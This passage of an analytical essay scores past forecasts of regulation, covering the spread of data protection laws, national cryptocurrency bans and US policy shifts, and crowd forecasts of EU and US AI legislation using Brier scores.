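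A straight line from 142 to 204 countries gives 174 for mid-March 2025. The count was 172, according to Greenleaf (2025), *172 Countries with Data Privacy Laws*, so growth was almost exactly on the projected pace halfway through the decade. Whether the count reaches 204 depends on whether that pace holds as fewer countries remain without a law. Greenleaf's 2019 survey counted 231 jurisdictions in total, which would leave 59 without a law in March 2025.

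| Assumption from March 2025 | Total at the end of 2029 |
|---|---|
| 6.2 new countries a year, as in the 2010s | 202 |
| 5.4 a year, Greenleaf's average since 2020 | 198 |
| 7.6% of the remaining countries each year, the rate since 2020 | 191 |

The last row is probably the most realistic of the three because it uses a hazard rate, and a country can adopt its first law only once. Its figure of 191 may be a little low, since the hazard rate has been rising from about 5% a year in the 2010s. But passing 200 would take a rate of about 13% a year, so the projection now looks more likely to fall just short than to succeed. An error of five or ten countries after ten years would still be a good result, and much better than the IAEA's range for new nuclear countries.

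The number of countries with data protection laws is easier to predict than when any one country will legislate, partly because surprises average out across some 200 countries. The pandemic slowed parliaments, and most of the new laws of 2019 and 2020 date from 2019 (Greenleaf, 2021, *Global data privacy laws 2021*). Another twelve countries then legislated between early 2021 and March 2022, so the pause barely affected the total, though it could ruin a forecast for one country.

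The total also depends on who is counting. In 2023, Greenleaf counted 162 countries, while the United Nations' trade and development body counted 137 out of 194. Early in 2025, the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a membership body, counted 144, according to Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey's *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries*. Its latest figure is 179 of 240 jurisdictions, in Simpson's *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory*. Most of the increase must come from a change in what the IAPP counts, since 35 countries did not legislate in a year or so. A forecast for 2030 is therefore incomplete unless it names the list it will be checked against.

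### Gartner's share of the world's population

Companies more often quote forecasts of the share of the world's population that privacy laws will cover. In September 2020 the consultancy Gartner (2020) predicted that "modern privacy regulations" would cover 65% of the world's population by 2023, up from 10% in 2020. It later predicted 75% by the end of 2024, a figure that the data security company Protegrity repeats on its website.

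Both forecasts look about right. Simpson estimates that data protection laws now cover over 6.6 billion people, or roughly 80% of the world's population. But Gartner's press release doesn't define "modern", and with 142 countries already on Greenleaf's list, the starting figure of 10% only makes sense if Gartner left out most older laws. Simpson's 80% includes some of those laws, so a stricter count would be lower.

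A population-weighted forecast of this kind depends mostly on China and India, which each have about 18% of the world's people. China passed its law in August 2021, and it took effect that November. India passed one in August 2023, four months before Gartner's first deadline, but the government issued the detailed rules only in November 2025 and gave companies up to 18 months to comply with most of them. Without India, Simpson's 80% falls to about 62%. Gartner was therefore roughly right if laws count from enactment, but wrong on both dates if they count from when their obligations take effect. Unlike in Greenleaf's totals, errors in population-weighted forecasts can't be counted on to cancel out.

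### Scoring the IAPP's predictions for 2020

Counts don't show which countries will act. The best source for that is the IAPP, which asks local experts every year what they expect in their own countries. IAPP's *2020 Global Legislative Predictions* (2020) covers 31 countries. The contributors, many of them privacy lawyers, gave no probabilities, but in ten entries their predictions about a new or overhauled data protection law were clear enough to score as a yes or a no. The Singapore entry is the least certain of these because it describes the changes as "set" for 2020 but also as still under consideration by the regulator.

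| Country | Forecast for 2020 | Passed in 2020? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Approval | No | Still under its 2000 law in early 2026 |
| India | Passage, after a committee reports | No | Bill withdrawn in 2022, different law passed in 2023 |
| Japan | Passage, in force probably in 2021 | Yes, June | In force April 2022 |
| New Zealand | In force by mid-2020 | Yes, June | In force December 2020 |
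| Singapore | Significant changes | Yes, November | Mostly in force from February 2021 |
| Switzerland | Final vote in spring | Yes, September | In force September 2023 |
| Canada | No significant change | No | Two reform bills lapsed |
| Chile | Bill unlikely to be finished | No | Passed in 2024 |
| Israel | No law like Europe's | No | Major amendment in 2024 |
| Zimbabwe | No adequate law | No | Passed in 2021 |

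The experts were right about eight of the ten countries. Always predicting "no law this year" would have been right about six. If the experts had been certain of every prediction, their Brier score would be 0.20, against 0.40 for always predicting no law. If they had given each prediction an 80% probability, they would have scored 0.16. Even a forecaster who knew in advance that four of the ten would legislate, and gave each country a 40% chance, would have scored 0.24.

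The choice of countries changes the size of these scores but not their order. If the other 21 entries count as forecasts of no new law, which is a fair reading of most of them, the experts' score falls to 0.065 and the persistence rule's to 0.129. Both scores fall because no other country of the 31 passed a comparable law that year.

The specialists did better than most of the evidence on expert forecasting would suggest, but the sample is small. A random pick of six of the ten countries would have had about a 7% chance of including all four that legislated. The specialists also had an easier task than the experts in Tetlock's study, because the deadline was less than a year away and parliaments publish the progress of their bills.

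Most of the experts' advantage may come from that public information. The entries report that the Swiss bill had been through both chambers and that New Zealand's had passed its second reading. Predicting a law only where the entry reported a vote in a full chamber would have picked those two countries and missed Japan and Singapore, so it would have been right for eight of the ten countries. The experts were also right for eight, but they predicted all four laws, plus two that never passed.

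Both of their mistakes were forecasts of a law that didn't come. India's contributor had warned readers to treat legislative predictions there with caution, because the governing party lacked a majority in the upper house. In Argentina, the government had sent its bill to Congress in September 2018, and the contributor reported a general belief that it would pass. It never did, and according to Bryant (2026), *Global Legislative Predictions 2026*, a successor bill from 2023 lapsed without a debate. The regulator is now drafting another, and the Argentine contributor again reports high expectations. A forecast of no reform in Argentina would have been correct every year from 2019 to 2025.

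The predictions of no change were often better argued. Chile's contributor expected the debate over a new constitution to crowd out everything else, and Canada's expected consultations and a cautious minority government. Both considered how much room the legislature had on its agenda, while the contributors for India and Argentina concentrated on the merits and momentum of the bill. Canada's reform was still a bill in early 2021, when Privacy Laws & Business' *145 privacy laws and counting…* reviewed pending reforms.

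The experts were also too optimistic about dates, even when they were right about the law. New Zealand's law came into force about five months later than expected, the Swiss vote slipped from spring to September, and Japan's amendments applied in 2022. Brazil's contributor thought there was no political will to postpone the country's new law, due to take effect in August 2020. The president postponed it by decree, but the Senate rejected the postponement and the law took effect in September.

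Later editions also tended to predict dates that were too early. The Australian entry in IAPP's *Global Legislative Predictions 2023* (2023) predicted a bill to amend the Privacy Act, with the changes possibly taking effect in the second half of 2023 or in 2024. Parliament passed a first set of reforms at the end of 2024, and a central part, a right to sue for serious invasions of privacy, took effect in June 2025.

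Scoring every edition would be far more useful than scoring one year's ten forecasts, because it would show whether 2020 was typical and which kinds of expert forecast best. The material is public, so someone would only need to code the entries before looking up the outcomes, which was not done for the table above.

### What a bill is worth

The Indian and Argentine bills were both before their parliaments when the experts wrote, so a bill does not guarantee a law. Greenleaf's surveys help to estimate how often bills become law, because they list countries with an official bill or a government draft as well as those with a law.

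Greenleaf (2015), *Global Tables of Data Privacy Laws and Bills*, lists 21 jurisdictions with such plans for a first law, but one of them, Antigua and Barbuda, had already passed its law in 2013. Of the other 20, three passed one within two years, eight within four, 11 within five and 15 by the end of 2022. On average, about 16% of those still without a law passed one each year, though the pace was slower at the start.

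Two later lists can be used to check the early years. The 2019 survey lists nine countries whose bills were new since 2016, and Swift lists 17 that were considering a law in March 2023.

| List | Countries with a bill | Law within about two years |
|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | 20 | 3: Chad, Qatar, Turkey |
| January 2019, new entries | 9 | 4: Barbados, Egypt, Jamaica, Kenya |
| March 2023 | 17 | 5: El Salvador, Ethiopia, Guyana, Jordan, Malawi |

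Of 46 bills, 12 (26%) became law within about two years. That is probably the best starting estimate for a forecaster when a government publishes a data protection bill. It is much lower than readers of news reports about a bill would tend to expect, and lower than the IAPP's contributors in India and Argentina expected. Bills to replace an existing law passed at about the same rate. Of the ten in the 2019 survey, three passed within two years (South Korea, New Zealand and Thailand), and all but Argentina's and Tunisia's had passed by the end of 2024.

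So most bills do become law eventually. Versions of Turkey's bill had existed since 2003 before it became law in 2016, and Barbados passed a law in 2019 after a 2005 draft on which Greenleaf could find no progress. But Honduras, whose bill had reached its congress by January 2015, was still on the list of countries considering one eight years later. A forecaster can be fairly confident that a country with a bill today will have a law by 2030, but should not expect it to pass next year.

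Lists of bills also omit many countries that later pass laws. Greenleaf's count rose by 23 in the four years after January 2015, and at most nine of the new countries had been on his list of bills. Of the twelve that legislated in 2017 and 2018, the list had included Brazil, the Cayman Islands, Mauritania, Niger and St Kitts and Nevis, but not Algeria, Bahrain, Bhutan, China, Guinea, Lebanon or Panama. Some of these governments went quickly from a plan to a law, and campaigners complained that Panama had rushed. China was different, because Greenleaf added it after deciding that its cybersecurity and e-commerce laws together met his definition.

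A data protection bill still helps predict which countries will pass a law. About 40% of the countries with a bill in 2015 had a law four years later, compared with about 14% of the hundred or so without a bill. But the second group was five times as large, so it produced most of the new laws, and an analyst who followed only the countries with bills would not have anticipated them.

### Does the Brussels effect explain the spread?

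The most common explanation for all this legislation is the EU's influence. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied to governments and companies since May 2018, gives people rights over their data and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. Bradford's term for the EU's influence on rules abroad, the "Brussels effect", covers two different processes.

European data protection rules spread abroad in two ways. A company may apply one market's rules everywhere if that market is too large to abandon, its rules are strict and well enforced, and running a separate version of the product for it is expensive. Goldsmith and Wu described an early case, in which Microsoft changed its Passport log-in service for users worldwide after European regulators objected. Governments also copy the rules into their own law. A company that already meets the European standard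 has less reason to oppose such a law at home and may prefer that its local competitors face it too.

European law gives governments a further incentive to adopt data protection laws. Under the GDPR, as under the 1995 directive it replaced, companies can send personal data freely to a country whose protection the European Commission has judged "adequate". Gartner relied on this incentive in its forecast, expecting lawmakers to seek parity with the GDPR so that their companies could reach a larger market.

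There is good evidence that the EU has influenced the content of these laws. Greenleaf told Swift that the GDPR is usually the single most important influence on a country's new or revised law, although countries pick different parts of it. *Now 157 Countries* (Greenleaf, 2022) found substantial European influence in most of the previous year's twelve laws. *Global trends in privacy laws*, by Annear, Bird and colleagues at the law firm Freshfields, gives a more cautious account, describing the GDPR as a menu from which each jurisdiction has made its own selection.

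It is harder to show that the EU caused countries to legislate when they did. Eighty countries had data protection laws by the end of 2009, before the Commission proposed the GDPR. About 5.5 countries a year adopted their first law from 2010 to 2018, and 5.4 a year have done so since 2020, so the GDPR's arrival did not speed up adoption. Defenders of the Brussels effect can reply that fewer countries were left without laws, so a steady pace means each remaining country became more likely to legislate, and that the 1995 directive had already been influencing countries in the same way for years. Both points are fair, but they make the theory difficult to test, because no recent period was free of European influence.

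Many data protection laws draw on European ideas, but the immediate reason for passing one was often local or regional. West African countries agreed in a regional treaty to pass such laws, and by early 2019 nine of the fifteen had done so. St Kitts and Nevis based its law largely on a model from an organisation of Caribbean states. According to one lawyer, Bahrain passed its law partly because Amazon planned to build data centres there.

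The IAPP's ten forecasts allow a small test of whether the wish for EU approval predicts timing. In January 2020, six of the ten countries already had an EU adequacy decision that they would need to keep under the new rules: Argentina, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand and Switzerland. A forecaster who predicted that only those six would reform their laws that year would have been right about Japan, New Zealand, Switzerland, Chile, India and Zimbabwe, and wrong about the other four. Predicting "no law" for all ten countries would also have scored six out of ten.

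The incentive of an EU adequacy decision also turned out weaker than it looked. In 2019 Greenleaf warned that time was running out for Argentina, New Zealand and Israel, whose status the Commission was due to review. In January 2024 the Commission renewed all eleven decisions it had made under the old directive, including Argentina's, although Argentina had kept its law from 2000. A country that can keep its status without reforming has little reason to hurry. Fewer than twenty countries and territories have ever held an adequacy decision, so most of the 172 with data protection laws either didn't want one or didn't get one.

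The United States is the biggest exception. It trades more with Europe than almost any other country, yet a federal privacy bill failed again in 2024. Its government has negotiated arrangements that let individual companies certify that they meet European standards. The European Commission approved the latest of these in July 2023. American states have gone further than the federal government. According to DataGuidance's *10 moments that shaped the year 2023*, eight passed comprehensive privacy laws that year, bringing the total to 13. A country large enough to bargain can apparently get most of the benefit of a European-style law without passing one.

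None of the 13 Pacific island jurisdictions in Greenleaf's 2019 table had a data protection law, and nine Pacific countries still had none in 2023. Greenleaf found nothing that united the 36 UN members with neither a law nor a bill, and certainly no principled opposition. Many of them are small or poor, and by the UN's count only 48% of the least developed countries had a law. A government's capacity to write and administer a data protection law may predict whether it adopts one better than its trade with Europe does.

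We could predict perfectly which countries will adopt a data protection law and still know little about how strict those laws will be. Greenleaf warns that his list records only whether a law meets minimum formal standards, and that China's law exists alongside a system of mass surveillance. In *Global data privacy laws 2025* (Greenleaf, 2025), he now considers revisions of existing laws more important than first laws. For the next decade, it therefore matters more to predict how strict a country's law will be than whether it will have one, and Europe's example may start to encourage looser laws. The European Commission has proposed loosening parts of the GDPR, and Australia's contributor to the IAPP's 2026 predictions already saw less appetite in Australia for matching it.

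## Cryptocurrency: do economic and political indicators predict bans?

Most countries now have a data protection law, but governments have gone in opposite directions on cryptocurrency, digital tokens such as Bitcoin that people can send to each other without a bank. In September 2021, El Salvador made Bitcoin legal tender and China declared all cryptocurrency transactions illegal. Bans like China's are a good test of how well structural indicators predict regulation, because economists and political scientists have measured nearly every country's monetary policy and political system for decades.

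### Why a government would want a ban

Ba and Şen (2024), in *Explaining variation in national cryptocurrency regulation*, argue that governments ban cryptocurrency to keep control of their money. Their reasoning is easiest to follow for a government with a fixed exchange rate. If people can move money abroad freely, such a government has to set interest rates to defend the exchange rate, even when its own economy needs something else. Many governments avoid this by limiting how much foreign currency people may buy. Cryptocurrency weakens those limits:

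1. Banks enforce the limits, because people normally need a bank to turn local money into dollars.
2. Someone who buys Bitcoin with local money and sells it abroad for dollars avoids the bank.
3. If enough people do this, the central bank has to spend its dollar reserves or let the currency fall.
4. The government therefore wants a ban. An autocratic government can usually impose one, while a democratic one may have to overcome courts, voters and companies.

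Bans should then cluster where the exchange rate is fixed, the government controls movements of capital, and the regime is autocratic.

Morocco fits this closely. It keeps its currency within a band against the euro and the dollar, and its Foreign Exchange Office, which enforces the currency controls, has treated cryptocurrency transactions as an offence since November 2017. The North Africa Post's *Crypto Inflows to Morocco Reach $14.6 Billion Despite Bitcoin Slump* reports that Moroccans use crypto-assets to get dollars without the ceilings and paperwork the controls impose. El Salvador, the opposite case, has used the US dollar since 2001, so its government had no exchange rate to defend.

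Ba and Şen also conclude that cryptocurrency threatens the dollar less than many people think, because the governments most opposed to American financial power have strong reasons to ban it. Sanctions complicate this, because a government cut off from dollars may see cryptocurrency's ability to bypass banks as more of a benefit than a threat. Russia legalised cryptocurrency mining in 2024 and began letting companies use cryptocurrency in foreign trade, because sanctions had made ordinary payments difficult. The OECD's *Developments in crypto-asset markets* estimates that sanctioned organisations and countries received about $180 billion in crypto-assets between 2020 and 2025.

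### What the regressions found

Shirakawa and Korwatanasakul (2020), in *Cryptocurrency Regulations*, found no clear sign that capital controls predict a country's cryptocurrency rules. They sorted 218 countries by their rules in 2018 and counted 22 that banned cryptocurrency, 61 that regulated it, and 135 that allowed it freely or had no specific rules. They fitted an ordered probit, a regression for outcomes with a natural order, to the 124 countries with full data. They used economic and political indicators from three years earlier to allow time for legislation.

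- **Government effectiveness:** a one-unit rise, which seems to mean going from the bottom of the world ranking to the top, lowered the probability of a ban by 26 percentage points.
- **Income:** among equally effective governments, a country 2.7 times as rich was about 12 points more likely to have a ban.
- **Openness to capital:** a one-unit rise lowered the probability by about five points, but the 95% range ran from 18 points lower to nine points higher.
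- **Democracy:** when they replaced government effectiveness with a democracy score, more democratic countries had looser rules.

The income result may be partly an artefact of the coding. A poor country that had not yet written any rules counted as fully liberal, the same as one that had chosen to allow cryptocurrency. The coding also classed North Korea as a country that regulates cryptocurrency.

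The two studies agree about democracy. They seem to disagree about capital controls, but a range that wide doesn't rule out a substantial effect. The model also doesn't include whether the exchange rate is fixed, so it doesn't test half of the monetary argument.

Neither result shows how well a forecaster could pick out the countries with bans. Someone who said in 2018 that no country had a ban would have been right about 196 of the 218, or 90%. Shirakawa and Korwatanasakul do not report whether their model classifies countries more accurately than that, and they do not test it on countries left out of the estimation. With 22 bans and many possible indicators, overfitting is a real risk.

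Feridun (2025), in *Drivers of cryptocurrency regulation*, studied whether countries applied their tax laws or anti-money-laundering laws to cryptocurrency in November 2021. Such regulation was more common where perceived corruption and bribery were higher, and less common where countries scored higher on price-stability policy and on their anti-money-laundering framework. These results are not suited to predicting bans, because the outcome does not separate countries that banned cryptocurrency from those that did not. At least six countries that banned it outright (Algeria, Bangladesh, Egypt, Morocco, Qatar and Tunisia) also applied anti-money-laundering laws to it, so they fall in the same category as the United States and Germany.

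### Counting the bans

The best-known counts of cryptocurrency bans come from the Law Library of Congress. Its *Regulation of Cryptocurrency Around the World* (2018) covered 130 countries and listed eight with an absolute ban, which makes all dealings illegal, and 15 with an implicit ban. *New Report on “Regulation of Cryptocurrency Around the World” Published* defines an implicit ban as one that stops banks from dealing in cryptocurrency or serving people who do, or that closes the exchanges where people trade it. The 2021 update of *Regulation of Cryptocurrency Around the World* found nine absolute and 42 implicit bans, so the total rose from 23 to 51 in under four years.

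Most of that rise came from surveying more countries. ProPakistani, a news site, reprinted most of the 2021 table, and comparing it with the contents page of the 2018 report shows that 23 of the 51 bans were in countries the earlier survey had not covered, such as Nigeria, Turkey and Tunisia. Among the original 130 countries, the count rose only from 23 to 28. Even that smaller rise is overstated, because the 2018 report left Vietnam off its list of bans, although its summary said that Vietnam banned all cryptocurrency activities.

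The 51 bans are not all separate decisions, either. Twelve of the implicit ones are in the two African currency unions that use the CFA franc, which has a fixed rate against the euro, and each union has a single central bank. A regression that treated these as twelve independent countries would show strong support for the link between fixed exchange rates and bans, even though they have only two central banks between them. One of the twelve, the Central African Republic, made Bitcoin legal tender in April 2022, five months after the survey, and repealed the law the following year.

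### Which bans lasted

Twelve countries appear on at least one of the two lists of absolute bans. The 2021 list of nine comes from Business Insider, and the last column comes from several trackers and news reports.

| Country | 2018 | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria | Absolute | Absolute | Banned, with a harsher law since 2025 |
| Bangladesh | Implicit | Absolute | Banned |
| Bolivia | Absolute | Implicit | Lifted in 2024 |
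| China | Implicit | Absolute | Banned, restated in February 2026 |
| Egypt | Absolute | Absolute | Banned, with new rules in draft |
| Iraq | Absolute | Absolute | Banned |
| Morocco | Absolute | Absolute | Banned; licensing bill not yet in parliament |
| Nepal | Absolute | Absolute | Banned |
| Pakistan | Absolute | Implicit | Licensing |
| Qatar | Implicit | Absolute | Probably still banned |
| Tunisia | Not covered | Absolute | Banned |
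| United Arab Emirates (UAE) | Absolute | Implicit | Licensing |

The entries for Bangladesh, Iraq, Nepal and Tunisia have the weakest support because they rely on *Worldwide crypto legality map*, from the anonymous site WhereLegalCrypto. RegAlert, a compliance service, lists Egypt as "restricted", while WhereLegalCrypto lists it as banned. Qatar issued rules for digital tokens in 2024 but left cryptocurrencies out of them.

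Five of the eight absolute bans from 2018 are still in force, which implies a hazard rate of about 5.7% a year. At least eight of the nine from 2021 remain, which implies a rate of 2.3% or less, close to the 2% found for rankings of Europe and the United States. A certain forecast in 2018 that every ban would last to 2026 would have a Brier score of 0.375, while the same forecast made in 2021 would score 0.11 at worst.

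Much of the gap between the two lists comes from how policies were classified. In April 2018 the central banks of India and Pakistan told banks to cut their ties with cryptocurrency businesses. Fortune (2018) noted that neither order seemed to ban people from owning cryptocurrency. Two months later the Law Library classed Pakistan's order as an absolute ban and did not list India as having a ban of any kind. By 2021 it had reclassified Pakistan's ban as implicit, although the order was still in force, so the new label reflected a change in coding rather than in Pakistan's stance.

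Pakistan later changed its stance. It set up a regulator in 2025, and after a Virtual Assets Act in 2026 the central bank let banks open accounts for licensed companies, according to The Express Tribune's *SBP opens formal banking to licensed virtual asset service providers*.

In 2018, the structural argument would have predicted which of the eight bans would be dropped no better than persistence. That year Freedom House, an American organisation that grades countries' political freedom, rated Algeria, Egypt, Iraq and the UAE "not free" and Bolivia, Morocco, Nepal and Pakistan "partly free". A forecaster who expected the "not free" countries to keep their bans and the others to drop them would have been right about Algeria, Egypt, Iraq, Bolivia and Pakistan, and wrong about Morocco, Nepal and the UAE. Persistence also gets five out of eight right.

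The monetary indicators would have done worse, because they did not change when countries lifted their bans. Bolivia still had its official fixed rate against the dollar when it lifted its ban. By then it was short of dollars, and cryptocurrency offered companies another way to pay foreign suppliers. The UAE has had the same dollar peg since the 1990s, and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) describes it as a hub for digital assets that courts cryptocurrency companies. Pakistan still controls capital movements.

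Democracy was a somewhat better predictor for the weaker bans. ProPakistani's copy of the 2021 table gives a later status for 12 of the 15 countries that had an implicit ban in 2018. Bangladesh, China and Qatar tightened to an absolute ban, six kept their implicit bans, and Colombia, Lithuania and Taiwan dropped off the list. All three that dropped off are democracies, while only one of the other nine (Lesotho) was. If three of the 12 had dropped off at random, the chance of all three being democracies would be about 2%.

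But some autocracies have since moved the other way. Bahrain and the UAE now license cryptocurrency companies, while Kuwait, another Gulf monarchy with a managed currency, prohibited almost all dealings in 2023. Turkmenistan should be an ideal candidate for a ban because it has a fixed exchange rate, strict currency controls and one of the most closed governments in the world. The Law Library listed it as having an implicit ban in 2021, but since January 2026 its law has allowed licensed companies to mine and trade cryptocurrency.

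Cryptocurrency prices have not reliably predicted when bans happen. Several bans came close to a price peak, including Morocco's in November 2017, Algeria's in 2018 and China's in September 2021. A link is plausible because a boom draws in ordinary savers and worries central banks, but the pattern did not hold in the next boom. The OECD reports that the market reached a record $4.4 trillion in October 2025, when Pakistan and Vietnam were replacing restrictions with regulation. Of the twelve countries in the table, only Algeria clearly tightened its law, adding prison terms of up to a year for offences that include owning cryptocurrency.

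A country's written stance is also a poor guide to how much its people use cryptocurrency. The *Cryptocurrency Regulation Tracker* from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, covers 75 countries and found general bans in ten of them in July 2025. It found only a weak link between restrictions and how many people use cryptocurrency. Morocco received $14.6 billion in crypto-assets in the year to June 2026, and Algeria received $8.1 billion.

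### The ban India never passed

India produced the most prominent failed forecast in this field. The sequence began with the central bank's order of 2018, which the Supreme Court overturned in March 2020 because it violated the constitutional freedom to trade. Officials and journalists then expected a ban three times:

- In 2020, Angie Lau, the editor of the news site Forkast, relayed a report that the government had drafted a cabinet note proposing a ban. The source was an unnamed official.
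- In early 2021, lawmakers expected a bill that would have punished violations with up to ten years in prison, a fine or both, according to Fortune (2021). Parliament did not pass it.
- In November 2021, the government posted a description of a new bill that would prohibit all private cryptocurrencies, with "certain exceptions" to promote the underlying technology.

The last of these convinced many people. Fortune (2021) reported that the central bank wanted a complete ban and that some cryptocurrencies fell by more than 20% on the Indian exchange WazirX, but by much less on foreign exchanges. Even the Law Library's post about its own survey mentioned that India was reportedly preparing to ban private cryptocurrencies. In February 2022 the government announced a tax and a digital rupee. Fortune (2022) reported that the government still had to introduce a bill and would "consult widely" first.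 Nearly five years later, India taxes cryptocurrency gains at 30% and makes exchanges register with its financial intelligence unit, but it has neither a ban nor a general cryptocurrency law.

None of the reports gave a probability. A forecast made in November 2021 that gave a ban an 80% chance would have had a Brier score of 0.64 (lower is better), and a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. A forecast of 26%, the rate at which data protection bills became law within about two years, would have scored 0.07, even though that rate comes from a different subject. A forecast of no change would have scored 0.

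The price drop was also a sort of forecast, but it can't be converted into a probability of a ban. A 20% discount could reflect a 20% chance of losing everything or a 40% chance of losing half. The wrong forecast also hurt some investors. *India’s indecision on a crypto crackdown leaves investors and exchanges in limbo* (Mukherji, 2021) describes Sunil Nair, a consultant of retirement age who bought Bitcoin in December 2020 and sold it within about three months because he feared a ban.

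Structural factors did not clearly predict whether India would ban cryptocurrency. Its capital controls and managed currency made a ban more likely, but its democracy and strong courts made one less likely, and a forecaster would have needed to know which mattered more. The Supreme Court's ruling was a good clue, because it had already removed one restriction and could have been cited in a challenge to the next.

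There are few crowd forecasts on bans, and most came late. Metaculus posted *Will a country other than China shut down a cryptocurrency exchange* in 2017, after China's large exchanges had announced they would close. A question about China itself, asked a few months earlier, would have been more useful.

### The American turn

A ban was never likely in the United States. Metaculus' *Will anyone be convicted in the US for the possession of Bitcoin* (2021) covers the period up to 2060, and its 88 forecasters put the chance at 4%, or about 0.1% a year if spread evenly. The forecast can't be scored yet and concerns only the most extreme kind of ban, but it is consistent with the fixed-rate argument, since the United States has a floating currency, free movement of capital and elections.

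The American surprise was a change in how the government treated an industry it already tolerated. Until the end of 2024, federal agencies mostly applied old financial laws to cryptocurrency companies by suing them. Four things then happened within five months of 2025:

1. On 6 March President Trump ordered the creation of a strategic Bitcoin reserve.
2. In April the Justice Department told prosecutors to stop bringing one of their main charges, running an unlicensed money-transmitting business, in cryptocurrency cases, as the newsletter writer Molly White recounts.
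3. In July Trump signed the GENIUS Act, the first federal law written for stablecoins, which are tokens that their issuers promise to keep at a fixed value, nearly always one dollar. Issuers must hold enough reserves to back the tokens and follow anti-money-laundering rules.
4. In the same month the House of Representatives passed a wider bill on how to regulate other digital assets. The Senate was still considering it when ICIJ published its survey later that year.

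Whether this counts as loosening depends on the definition. The industry supported the stablecoin law and considers it a victory, but the law also placed new federal duties on companies that previously had no federal law specific to them. A forecaster who predicted in 2023 that America would "regulate crypto" and one who predicted that it would "go easy on crypto" could both claim to have been right.

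One crowd forecast about this period that has a score is Metaculus' *Will a US Bitcoin strategic reserve be announced before 20 January 2029?* (2024), in which 103 forecasters gave a 90% probability, for a Brier score of 0.01. The score is good, but the question was easy because Metaculus opened it nine days after the election and Trump had promised a Bitcoin stockpile during the campaign. The 90% is also probably the crowd's closing figure. A reserve also isn't a rule that permits or restricts anything.

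No indicator in the models changed between 2023 and 2025, so none could have predicted the turn in American policy. But the monetary argument works in reverse for the United States. The same tokens that weaken Morocco's control of its currency spread the use of the dollar, which gives Washington a reason to license them. According to the Atlantic Council, 99% of stablecoins are pegged to the dollar, and 80% of dollar-backed stablecoin flows in 2024 were outside the United States. This would have been a reasonable basis for predicting the direction of American policy but not the year, since stablecoins were already overwhelmingly dollar-based when earlier stablecoin bills failed in Congress.

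The timing of the US policy shift depended on an election, and knowing the winner would not have been enough to predict the policy. Trump called Bitcoin a scam in 2021, so a forecaster that summer who correctly foresaw his return to office would have expected a hostile government. By mid-2024, his campaign promises were a better clue, as was the more than $100 million that a political action committee backed by cryptocurrency companies was putting into that year's congressional races. Both are measurable, but they are signs of what politicians will do next, not lasting features of the country.

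Some parts of the new stance will probably last longer than others. The Senate passed the stablecoin law by 68 votes to 30, with many Democrats in favour, so a change of president alone is unlikely to undo it. The Justice Department's instruction is a memo, which the next administration could withdraw on its first day. A forecast for 2030 should therefore estimate separately how likely each is to remain in force.

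## How forecasts of AI laws have done

Hardly anyone gave a probability for a cryptocurrency ban or a nuclear phase-out in advance. People have done so for AI laws, on forecasting platforms and prediction markets, so some real forecasts can be scored. The main difficulty is timing, because the forecast still on record is usually the last one made before the outcome was known.

### When the EU would pass its law

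*When will the EU pass the AI Act?* (PhilippSchoenegger, 2021) opened on Metaculus in December 2021, eight months after the European Commission proposed the Act. The last median date from its 55 forecasters was 30 May 2024, nine days after ministers gave the Act its final approval on 21 May. But Parliament had approved the text in March, and by then forecasters mainly needed to know when ministers would meet. The median from 2022 would be a much better test of foresight.

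In August 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung forecast in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that negotiations on the Act might take another one or two years. It passed 21 months later. They also thought lawmakers might add rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which companies build other products. The Commission's proposal had no specific rules for these models, but the final Act does.

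Metaculus also has a question on those rules, *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023). It opened in October 2023, and its last forecast was 99%, which was correct. But EU negotiators had agreed on the rules that December, seven months before the question resolved, so anyone who followed the news could have made the same forecast.

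The EU's timetable was somewhat uncertain even a few days before an event. Metaculus' *Will the EU Parliament endorse a negotiating mandate for the AI Act* (2023) asked on 3 June whether Parliament would vote before 16 June, and 33 forecasters gave that a 62% chance. Parliament voted on 14 June, which gave the forecast a Brier score of 0.14. Good Judgment Open's *Will the adopted EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act be published* (2023) set a deadline of 25 May 2024 for the Act to appear in the EU's official journal. The journal published it on 12 July, so the answer was no. A forecaster who predicted the exact day of adoption could still have got this question wrong by treating adoption and publication as the same event.

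### The federal law that did not come

Forecasts of an American AI law were much less accurate. In January 2025, 25 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Will the US pass a federal bill on AI regulation* gave a 65% chance that one would pass before 2026, with the middle half of their answers between 49% and 90%. None passed, so their forecast scored 0.42. A 50% forecast would have scored 0.25, and a 0% forecast a perfect 0.

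Two other groups forecast nearly the same thing. Traders on Manifold, a play-money market, bet on *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?* The RAND Forecasting Initiative, run by the American research organisation RAND, asked its own crowd *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates*.

| Date | Platform | Chance of a US law by the end of 2025 | Brier score |
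|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Manifold | 43% | 0.18 |
| January 2025 | Metaculus | 65% | 0.42 |
| July 2025 | Manifold | 15% | 0.02 |
| July 2025 | RAND Forecasting Initiative | 1% | 0.0001 |
| August 2025 | Metaculus | 5% | 0.003 |
| October 2025 | Manifold | 15% | 0.02 |
| October 2025 | Metaculus | 1% | 0.0001 |

The final forecasts from Metaculus and RAND are weak evidence of how well each did, even though they look superb, because the probability that something will happen by a deadline falls as the deadline approaches. Suppose the Metaculus crowd in January had believed that the chance was the same every month. A 65% chance over eleven months implies about 9% a month. At that rate, the forecast would have fallen to 35% by mid-August and 2% by the last week of December without any new information.

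By August the crowd's forecast had fallen to 5%, far below the 35% calculated from the passing of time alone, probably because forecasters had watched Congress do very little for seven months. This updating helps a company that checks the forecast every week, but not one that had to decide in January.

Metaculus's partial remedy is to set a "spot scoring time" soon after a question opens and grade the crowd on its forecast at that time. For the question about the date of the EU's law, this was two days after opening. To compare forecasters on AI laws, it would be better to use these scores or a fixed horizon, such as one year before the deadline.

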